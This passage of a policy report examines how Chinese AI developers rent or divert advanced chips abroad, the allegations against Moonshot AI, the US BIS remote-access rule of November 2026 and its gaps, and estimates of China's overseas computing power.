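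The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Sending 500 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take little more than an hour. Even a very large model is small compared with its training data. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take about six hours to send at one byte each. The engineers therefore needed the suitcases only on the outward trip, and would not have needed them for a second run on the same data.

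In China, the company loads the weights onto its own or rented servers and begins inference. These servers can use different chips from those that trained the model if engineers adapt the software. The Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were increasingly using domestic chips for inference. Epoch AI researchers studied recruitment notices from six developers in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. They found no mention of foreign cloud computing, but this is weak evidence that the companies do not use it, since recruiters have little reason to say where rented servers are.

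### Alibaba, ByteDance and the DeepSeek exception

By late 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were among the groups training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times. They said such training had risen steadily since April 2025, when Washington restricted exports of the H20 chip to China.

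This timing is a little odd, because the H20 is mainly useful for inference. Companies without new H20s may have had to use their better Nvidia chips in China to serve users, leaving fewer for training. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance has confirmed or explained the move.

Unlike Alibaba and ByteDance, DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer of low-cost open models, trains in China, according to people familiar with the company. It built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans and works closely with Huawei, which has stationed a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. Earlier in 2026, American officials indicated that DeepSeek might also have used advanced Nvidia chips in violation of the controls, according to Thairath's *U.S. Accuses Chinese Startup Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's AI Model Technology* (2026).

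Some training has to stay in China, regardless of which chips are available abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that a company customising a model with a Chinese client's private data must do so inside the country.

### Serving customers abroad

Alibaba and ByteDance also use South-East Asian data centres to serve customers outside China. They would need foreign sites for this even without export controls, because nearby servers respond faster and some customers want their data to stay in their own country. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer of chatbots and video tools, earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue abroad, according to Wu and colleagues.

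A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia for use in Shanghai sends the model's weights to China, and these have strategic value, while serving a user in Jakarta from Malaysia sends China nothing of strategic value. The same cluster can do both jobs, even on the same day, so a Chinese tenant's presence at a site does not show whether it is training models for use in China or serving users elsewhere.

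Moonshot's search for chips in Europe is hard to classify as training or inference. The company discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips there, according to a CNBC report relayed in UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. Two of CNBC's sources said Moonshot wanted the chips for inference, and one also knew of interest in training. Moonshot needed capacity for both, because a chip shortage had led it to stop accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's launch and it was already planning a larger model. Inference in Europe could serve European customers or free chips in China for training.

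### Moonshot and the servers in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American rules. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". A GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 chips and Grace processors. Kratsios also accused the company of copying abilities from Anthropic's model Fable. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* noted that he published no evidence.

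The two claims about chips differ legally. Buying the servers clearly required a licence, while renting them was, in the words of Tom's Hardware, "apparently fair game" at the time.

China's embassy in Washington called the accusations "completely baseless". Five days after Kratsios's post, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) rejected the copying charge at length and claimed that many American companies had trained on the answers of Chinese models, but it did not address the Thai servers. Moonshot's reported reply does not answer the chip allegation either. The company told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext.

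Press reports since then support parts of the allegation but conflict on the details. The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers, because none had enough alone, and that its engineers had improved the links between the data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Bloomberg described a cluster of about 20,000 older Hopper chips supplied by Alibaba, and said that Moonshot also had access to Blackwells through South-East Asia. People close to Moonshot identified the Hopper chips as H200s. Alibaba told Reuters that this was "completely groundless", though it confirmed renting some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, according to Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3*.

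The accounts are compatible if Moonshot used different chips for different parts of the work. Twenty thousand H200s could have completed a training run as large as those for the largest open models of 2024 in about two months, so Moonshot may not have needed Thailand for K3. Kratsios did not name K3 when he wrote about the Thai servers. Moonshot probably used Blackwell chips somewhere, since several reports agree on it, but those reports rely on unnamed sources. No one has published a contract, the name of a Thai site or the number of servers.

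### Remote access, diversion and distillation

Moonshot has faced accusations of three practices that news reports often run together. They differ in what crosses the border.

| Practice | What crosses the border | Allegation against Moonshot | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Training data goes out; weights come back | Used GB300s in Thailand | Unnamed sources in press reports |
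| Diversion | The chips | Rented 32 B300 servers inside China | Financing documents that Moonshot disputes |
| Distillation | Questions go out; a foreign model's answers come back | Trained K3 on Fable's answers | None published for Fable |

The November 2026 rule restricts remote access without defining the term, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

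Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. A developer sends the other model many questions, records the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This training still requires chips, but the developer can use any chips, and hardware controls do not stop it from asking questions. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Hamit (2026), *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*. It is less clear whether Moonshot also used Fable. Researchers disagree over whether it had time to do so between the releases of Fable and K3, according to Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. A short interval makes it unlikely that Fable's answers shaped the whole of K3, but Moonshot could have used them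 in the last stage of training, which takes much less time.

Diverted chips can also be rented out, so diversion is easily confused with remote access. In November 2026 Bloomberg described financing documents for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, according to Stan (2026), *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. The owner, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The owner borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a bank, with the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. If the documents are genuine and nobody had a licence, someone diverted the chips before Moonshot rented them. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the owner, and its name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg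 asked for comment.

The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million a server, which Bloomberg put at about four and a half times the going rate in the United States. At that price, a company with a large model to train would save a lot by renting in Malaysia or Thailand, even after paying for flights, shell companies and months of preparation.

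## When renting computing power counts as an export

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology (the know-how needed to make or use goods), and a customer who rents computing power moves very little of any of these. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces, sending one of these items out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)".

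Chips that a cloud company rents out stay in their racks, which makes the rental hard to treat as an export. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that publishes commentary on export controls, says that an export requires something to move or somebody to disclose technology or source code, and that running a calculation involves neither.

### BIS's early advice on cloud computing

BIS took the same view in 2009. WilmerHale quotes its advice that selling computing capacity was outside the regulations because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the customer used the capacity to create controlled technology and then sent that technology abroad, the customer was the exporter.

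*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) summarises two more BIS opinions along these lines. In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud provider did not need licences for foreign technicians who could see controlled data on its network. In 2014 it concluded that letting people use a program online, without downloading it, was not an export of the program.

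Each opinion answered a question about particular facts, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for cloud computing. They also predate BIS's restrictions on AI chips. From October 2022, a Chinese company could rent chips that it could not legally buy, which made the 2009 advice far more valuable to cloud companies than BIS could have expected.

### The wording of 2023 and the rule that nobody enforced

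In October 2023 BIS introduced a licence requirement, effective 17 November, for advanced chips going to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described the purpose as restricting China's ability to modernise its military.

A chip can be "for" the company that buys or receives it, or "for" the company that will benefit from its work. The research firm Rhodium Group noticed the wider reading at the time, and its *All In* described the new rules as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service". But BIS did not expressly mention computing sold as a service, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out. Cloud companies in South-East Asia kept renting to Chinese customers, and the region's imports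 of advanced chips rose quickly.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made the ambiguity matter less, because it required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 12 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule.

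The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months because a press release does not repeal a regulation. GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, later concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to report new rules to Congress. BIS planned to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rescission came seven weeks after that date.

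The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the main data-centre chips from one section of the regulations (744.23) to another (742.6). Because of the delay, exporters could not tell whether BIS had also suspended that older requirement when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS added that bona fide data-centre operators whose activities were consistent with the regulations could keep using and servicing their chips until it told them otherwise.

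This clarified the rules for a Chinese subsidiary that wanted to buy chips in Malaysia, but did much less to clarify them for a Malaysian company that rented chips to one. The Malaysian company could read the last sentence of the guidance as permission to continue only if it already believed that renting to Chinese customers was consistent with the regulations.

### The Remote Access Security Act

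Congress tried to settle the matter through legislation. The House of Representatives first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

In the Senate, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee. Lawler offered the text again in June 2026 as an addition to a larger bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The bill had still not become law in mid-November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

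The bill would make "remote access" a separate activity that BIS may license, without changing the definition of an export. It defines remote access as a foreign person using an item under American jurisdiction over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access.

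The bill would not by itself restrict anyone. Latham & Watkins note that BIS would still have to write regulations specifying the items, customers and licensing policy. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

### Section 744.24

BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the Senate. In its press release of 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale take the phrase as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, while BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027.

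The main new control, section 744.24 of the regulations, requires a company to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer an advanced chip, or a server containing one, if it knows the item is going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

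BIS thus still controls the hardware. The licence is for moving the chip, and whether one is required depends on what the data centre does with its computing power. BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions applies.

A chip can also come under section 744.24 after it has been installed. If a data centre that served only Malaysian banks starts renting to a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the company holding the chips needs a licence even if it had no part in importing them. American companies' data centres abroad get no exemption, so Oracle would now need a licence to rent Tencent 100,000 chips in Indonesia.

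The section covers access "to or for" restricted companies, wording meant to catch intermediaries. A Singapore company that rents chips and trains a model on them for a client in Beijing counts as providing access for that client. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the control as also covering the supply of models to restricted companies. The developer with the suitcases registered a Malaysian company in 2025, but that company would not help the developer today if the supplier traced the ownership.

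### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Exceeding the threshold takes at least 758 H100s (15,832 TPP each) or 334 B200s (36,000 TPP each).

The table compares the 2025 Malaysian job and some other reported deals with the threshold. INF Tech's Blackwell chips are assumed to have been B200s.

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian job, 2025 | 2,400 H100s (assumed) | 38 million | 3 |
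| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (considered) | 7,000 B200s | 252 million | 21 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The Diffusion Rule had a small-order exception that let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that. It is about a tenth of the 10 megawatts in BIS's guidance of May 2025, since the 95 H100 servers needed to cross it draw just under one megawatt.

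A Chinese developer that stays under the limit could still adapt an existing model to a new task or serve a modest number of users, but it could not train a leading model in any reasonable time. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 757 H100s would need more than four years to do the computation used to train the largest open models of 2024. The developer with the suitcases, held to 94 servers, would have needed almost ten months to do what 300 servers could do in three.

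WilmerHale describes the threshold as covering all the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, rather than each customer's share. On that reading, eight Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each at the same site would together exceed it. The limit also appears to depend on the number of chips, regardless of how long they are rented, since none of the passages that the law firms quote mentions a rental period. If so, renting 800 H100s for a weekend would count the same as renting them for five years.

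BIS also adds up access to computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings need not be near one another. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

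### What suppliers must find out

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a server company cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether people in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

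These checks are broader than the licence requirement. Suppliers must look for any ownership or control from a listed country, not only a headquarters or ultimate parent there. According to the National Law Review article, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rules through restructurings or spin-offs. A Singapore cloud company that is one-fifth owned by a Chinese shareholder might therefore show up in a check without needing a licence.

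According to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), suppliers who ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need one. BIS can tell a company directly that a particular sale needs a licence, regardless of what the company itself has found. How well these rules work against customers who conceal their identity will depend on enforcement.

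### Existing sites and recommender systems

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies on 19 November 2026 must have a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days later, if they want to continue. Even an operator that applies in good time therefore depends on how fast BIS processes the application. One that misses the date will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale point out that BIS neither identifies the prohibition these operators would otherwise be breaking nor defines "significant", though the word seems to refer to the 12 million threshold.

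Commercial recommender systems are exempt. BIS defines these as tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that picks the next item in a shopping app or social-media feed. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover any system that generates new content, and Legal 500 read it as also excluding recommenders that incorporate generative models.

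### Licences for five countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement is meant to prevent diversion, so it applies whatever the chips are for. BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

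Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. In Johor or Batam, an American cloud company can therefore bring in new B200s without a licence if it keeps its restricted customers below the threshold, while a Malaysian competitor needs a licence for even its first chip. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company in the transaction has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

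Japan is not on the list. A Japanese cloud provider can still import advanced chips without a licence if it serves no restricted customers, or few enough of them. Japan does not appear to restrict such rentals itself either. TIMEWELL's column argues that Japanese law has the same gap as American law, because it defines goods as movable property and the servers do not move.

BIS also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, the small-order exception and the controls on the weights of closed AI models. It kept the provision that applies American law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, BIS would have little control over an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Malaysia. Without the controls on weights, BIS now regulates the chips a Chinese company uses for training abroad but not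 the model it brings back to China.

### A Chinese company renting in Virginia

Under the November rule, a company needs no licence to rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese customer, although the chips total 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold. The chips have never left the United States, so nobody has exported them. Renting them out is not a transfer (in-country) either, because the regulations define this as a change within a foreign country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) likewise describes the control as applying to data centres outside the United States.

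The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap, since it covers access to any item under American jurisdiction, including items that never left the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* presents foreign access to computing hosted in the United States as the bill's main concern. Without the Act, the rule is stricter about a rack in Kuala Lumpur than about the same rack in Virginia. A practical argument for the difference is that American investigators can reach a company in Virginia much more easily than one in Malaysia. But the rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese developers, and it leaves out computing in the United States, which has more than any other country.

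### Several small sites that do not share work

Suppose instead that a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers in Japan. Each site supplies about 11 million TPP. If nothing connects the sites and none has other Chinese customers, no provider reaches the threshold, even though the company has about 33 million TPP in total.

The arrangement depends on the three sites not sharing a workload over digital links, so it would be hard to use for training one model across all of them. However, each provider might not know what the others were doing, and would then lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

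For inference, the company could copy a finished model to each site and send users to whichever was free. The providers' only connection would be the company balancing work between them, and it is unclear whether that makes the sites linked under BIS's definition. If it does not, the company could repeat the arrangement with 20 providers and serve users on 14,000 H100s. Many of the comments BIS receives will probably be about this definition, since legitimate cloud companies with several sites also need to know whether their sites count as linked.

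### DayOne and its short-video customer

DayOne's largest customer, almost certainly TikTok's owner ByteDance, is a restricted company because its headquarters are in Beijing. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power at DayOne's Nusajaya site, ByteDance would also exceed the rule's threshold by using about 1/770 of it.

It is less clear whether DayOne provides that access, because its customers bring their own servers. If a cloud company with no Chinese parent owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, that company is the provider and needs the licence. WilmerHale says the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, which might include a landlord, but a company that never logs in to the machines could fairly argue that it is not supplying computing. Section 744.24 does not cover ByteDance's own machines there if they are ordinary servers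 without advanced chips.

The recommender exemption looks as if BIS wrote it for a company like ByteDance, because the definition covers ranking content, which is how ByteDance chooses the next video for each viewer. But ByteDance also trains language models in South-East Asia, and according to WilmerHale's summary, the exemption covers only data centres that provide computing power solely for recommender systems. It would not cover a data centre whose chips rank videos by day and train a chatbot at night. If ByteDance keeps the two jobs in separate halls of the same campus, the outcome depends on whether BIS treats the halls as one data centre or as linked data centres.

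A developer can improve a pure video recommender by having a language model read captions and comments and passing the results to the ranking software. On Legal 500's reading, that addition could put the whole system outside the exemption, even though viewers would see only slightly better recommendations.

The exemption covers section 744.24 but not the separate licence requirement for five countries. A cloud company without an American parent therefore needs a licence to bring new chips into Johor for ByteDance's video feed, while the same chips for the same purpose at DayOne's Finnish sites would need only a report to BIS.

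### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. According to Greenberg Traurig's summary, BIS sees the rule as a logical extension of existing controls on who may receive advanced chips. BIS cites the risk that restricted companies could use large amounts of computing to speed up work on weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset military balances. Selling a chip to a Malaysian data centre is an export, and BIS has long made licences depend on how the buyer intends to use an item. It had already attached such a condition to H200 licences in January 2026, requiring the Chinese recipient to screen remote users.

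Much of the evidence on the other side comes from the government. BIS had advised that computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it later supported the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed the statute. McCormick, arguing for his bill, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model through remote access. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have, so BIS's support for the bill is not quite an admission that it lacked the power. McCormick also had a reason to make the gap sound as wide as possible. But a court could reasonably ask why the House had voted twice to grant the power if BIS already held it.

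Under the rule, BIS has a strong case where a supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will rent them to Chinese companies. Its case is weaker where chips are already installed and the operator takes on a Chinese tenant, because BIS then has to treat a rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. Its case is weakest where an existing rental has continued unchanged. A Malaysian operator that was renting 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company on 18 November and was still doing so on 20 November had not exported anything or put the chips to a new use. That may be why BIS threatened such operators with restrictions on future purchases instead of naming an offence. An operator that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips may comply without challenging the rule in court.

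A legal challenge would be difficult in any case. *Out of Control*, an article in the Chicago Journal of International Law, examined possible suits against another far-reaching American control, which covers foreign products made with American technology. It found that courts were unlikely to accept claims that the executive had exceeded its powers, because judges give great weight to national security. The November rule is more vulnerable in one respect, because a challenger could quote BIS's own earlier advice.

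### Whether the 2023 wording already covered renting

BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal for three years. It interpreted the 2023 wording to mean that chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, using more than half of its computing power. BIS said companies that had broken this requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", a report of their own violation that usually reduces the penalty.

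The 50 per cent test depends on the share of a site's chips that is rented out, while the new threshold is a fixed amount of computing power. A site with 500 H100s that rents 300 to ByteDance is below the 12 million TPP threshold but fails the older test. A site with 100,000 chips that rents out 40,000 passes the older test but far exceeds the new threshold. On BIS's reading, both controls now apply.

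BIS can reasonably argue from the wording that it changed nothing in November 2026 and only spelled out what a careful exporter should already have understood. The 2009 opinion concerned the company that provides computing, while the 2023 requirement binds the company that ships the chips. If Nvidia's distributor sends 5,000 H100s to a building that exists to serve one customer in Beijing, then in ordinary English the chips are for that customer.

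The National Law Review article calls the claim retroactive and is openly sarcastic about it, and Morrison Foerster describe BIS's statements about past deployments as "contestable". The main objection is that exporters lacked fair notice. Even an exporter who accepted the wider meaning of "for" could not have known that the threshold was half of a site's computing power, rather than a third or all of it. BIS could also have explained its reading in May 2026, when it issued guidance on this requirement, but instead it told bona fide operators that they need not stop. A supplier accused over a shipment in 2025 could also dispute which text was in force, since the Diffusion Rule had by then moved the requirement for the main chips to another section.

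American courts are reluctant to uphold penalties against people who had no fair warning of a rule. BIS would therefore have its strongest case where a Chinese customer took an entire site and the supplier's own records show that it knew. ByteDance has rented Aolani's first H100s since February 2025, which might be such a case, depending on how much of the site ByteDance used and what the supplier was told. Suppliers in that position have to decide whether to report themselves before anyone has established that they broke the law, and filing a disclosure makes it harder to dispute BIS's reading of the rule later.

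## How much of China's computing power is abroad

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power the November 2026 rule affects. Most estimates of the computing power Chinese companies use outside China in 2026 are around 1 million H100e. Estimates of China's total vary much more, so estimates of the share abroad range from a fifth to more than a third.

### What an estimate has to count

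Chinese companies get AI computing power from legal imports, domestic chips, diverted chips and remote access to chips abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated the total from all four at 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because researchers can work out Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales from their published accounts. ChinaTalk's estimate is about 460,000 H100e, nearly half of it H20s. Since then, Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the chips they cannot get, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards are useful mainly for simpler work, so researchers have to decide whether to include them.

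The number of domestic chips is a poor guide to their computing power. The same article puts Chinese supply in 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips, including 1.6 million from Huawei, but many of the chips are much weaker than an H100. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that Epoch AI expects the combined computing power of Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia ships worldwide. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

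Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. They lowered this figure to allow for unproven allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total, and got a median of 530,000. They also estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of brokers by the number of chips each one sells, which gave 700,000.

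Those two results are close, but both ranges are so wide that the agreement proves little. The assumed detection rate also comes partly from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period was 452,000 H100e. Most of the difference comes from 2025. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* attributes a figure of about two million diverted chips in 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's own report has a median of 466,000 chips, and the top of its range is about 1.1 million.

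Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American investigation, may be a case of both diversion and remote access. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia checked the company's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible diversion. If Chinese customers rent any of the other 86,000, that would count as remote access.

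Remote access is the hardest to measure, because the import records for a chip in Malaysia or Japan are the same whether a local bank or ByteDance ends up using it. Cloud companies could count what they rent directly to Chinese customers, but King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knows of no provider that reports the amount to the public or the US government.

### Four sets of estimates

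In its April count, ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of China's computing power, or about 1 million H100e, to remote access. Subtracting that and its figures for legal imports and smuggling from the total leaves about 900,000 H100e for domestic chips.

A second ChinaTalk article tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power China's AI services need. It estimated that answering users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running all the time. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 per cent of the time, so about 431,000 must be installed, and training brings the total to about 558,000. The article then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has ever bought are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 20 per cent gives 2.8 million, the same as the first article's total.

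This is weaker support than it looks. Assuming 10 per cent instead of 20 would have given 5.6 million chips, and assuming 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to allow for idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between questions or training runs. Applying the 20 per cent to the chips actually at work, about 270,000 including training, would give 1.4 million. The method estimates what China needs and cannot separate rented chips from owned ones.

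In May 2026, King estimated upper and lower limits for remote access alone. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e that leading chip designers sold between 2022 and the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left 16 million. She then removed what American AI developers use and sorted through the owners that Epoch AI does not name, which left about 9 million for rent worldwide. Chinese companies could reach that limit only by renting every available chip. Her lower limit of 670,000 comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and she thinks the true figure is probably near it if the reports are accurate.

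The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and forecasts 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. Remote access supplies 1 million of the 2026 total, or 22 per cent, and would supply 2.8 million of the 2027 total, or 32 per cent. Business Standard, citing Nikkei Asia, gives the Institute's shares as a quarter at the end of 2026 and a third at the end of 2027. The 2027 shares match, but Business Standard's 2026 share is a little higher, perhaps because of rounding or because the 1 million is for a month before December.

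The Institute also expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, the remaining 2.9 million H100e would be inside China. The Institute was still urging Washington to restrict remote access when it published these figures, so the forecast presumably does not account for the November rule.

In November, ChinaTalk published a new model and cut its estimate of the remote share to about a fifth. But it put the share at a third among chips that could train the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk asks readers to treat these numbers as illustrative.

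| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Remote access (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April | Early 2026 | All chips, owned or rented | About 1 million | 2.8 million | More than a third |
| King, lower limit | May 2026 | Rentals in press reports | 670,000 | No total | None given |
| King, upper limit | May 2026 | All chips for rent worldwide | 9 million | No total | None given |
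| Institute for Progress | 2026 | All chips, owned or rented | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 (forecast) | All chips, owned or rented | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |
| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | All chips, owned or rented | About 1.2 million | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | Chips that can train frontier models | About 1.2 million | About 3.6 million (implied) | A third |

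The two implied totals assume nearly all the rented chips are good enough for frontier training. ChinaTalk's comparison of its "entire rented pool" with 1.12 million H200s suggests they are.

### Why the shares differ

The remote figures in the table are close together, apart from King's upper limit and the forecast for 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate of the remote share fell from more than a third to a fifth, mainly because its total for China roughly doubled between April and November. Some of that increase is real, since Chinese chipmakers kept producing and Chinese companies kept buying, but some must come from the change of model. ChinaTalk does not separate the two.

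The estimates of a fifth and a third differ mostly because they count clusters of different sizes. To measure what the rule might do, ChinaTalk counts only clusters with more than 2,000 chips, which are large enough for frontier training. This gives a higher share abroad because it includes the large rented sites there but leaves out smaller clusters, most of which are in China. The one-fifth figure is the better guide to how many users Chinese companies can serve, while the one-third figure matters more for how quickly they can build the next leading model.

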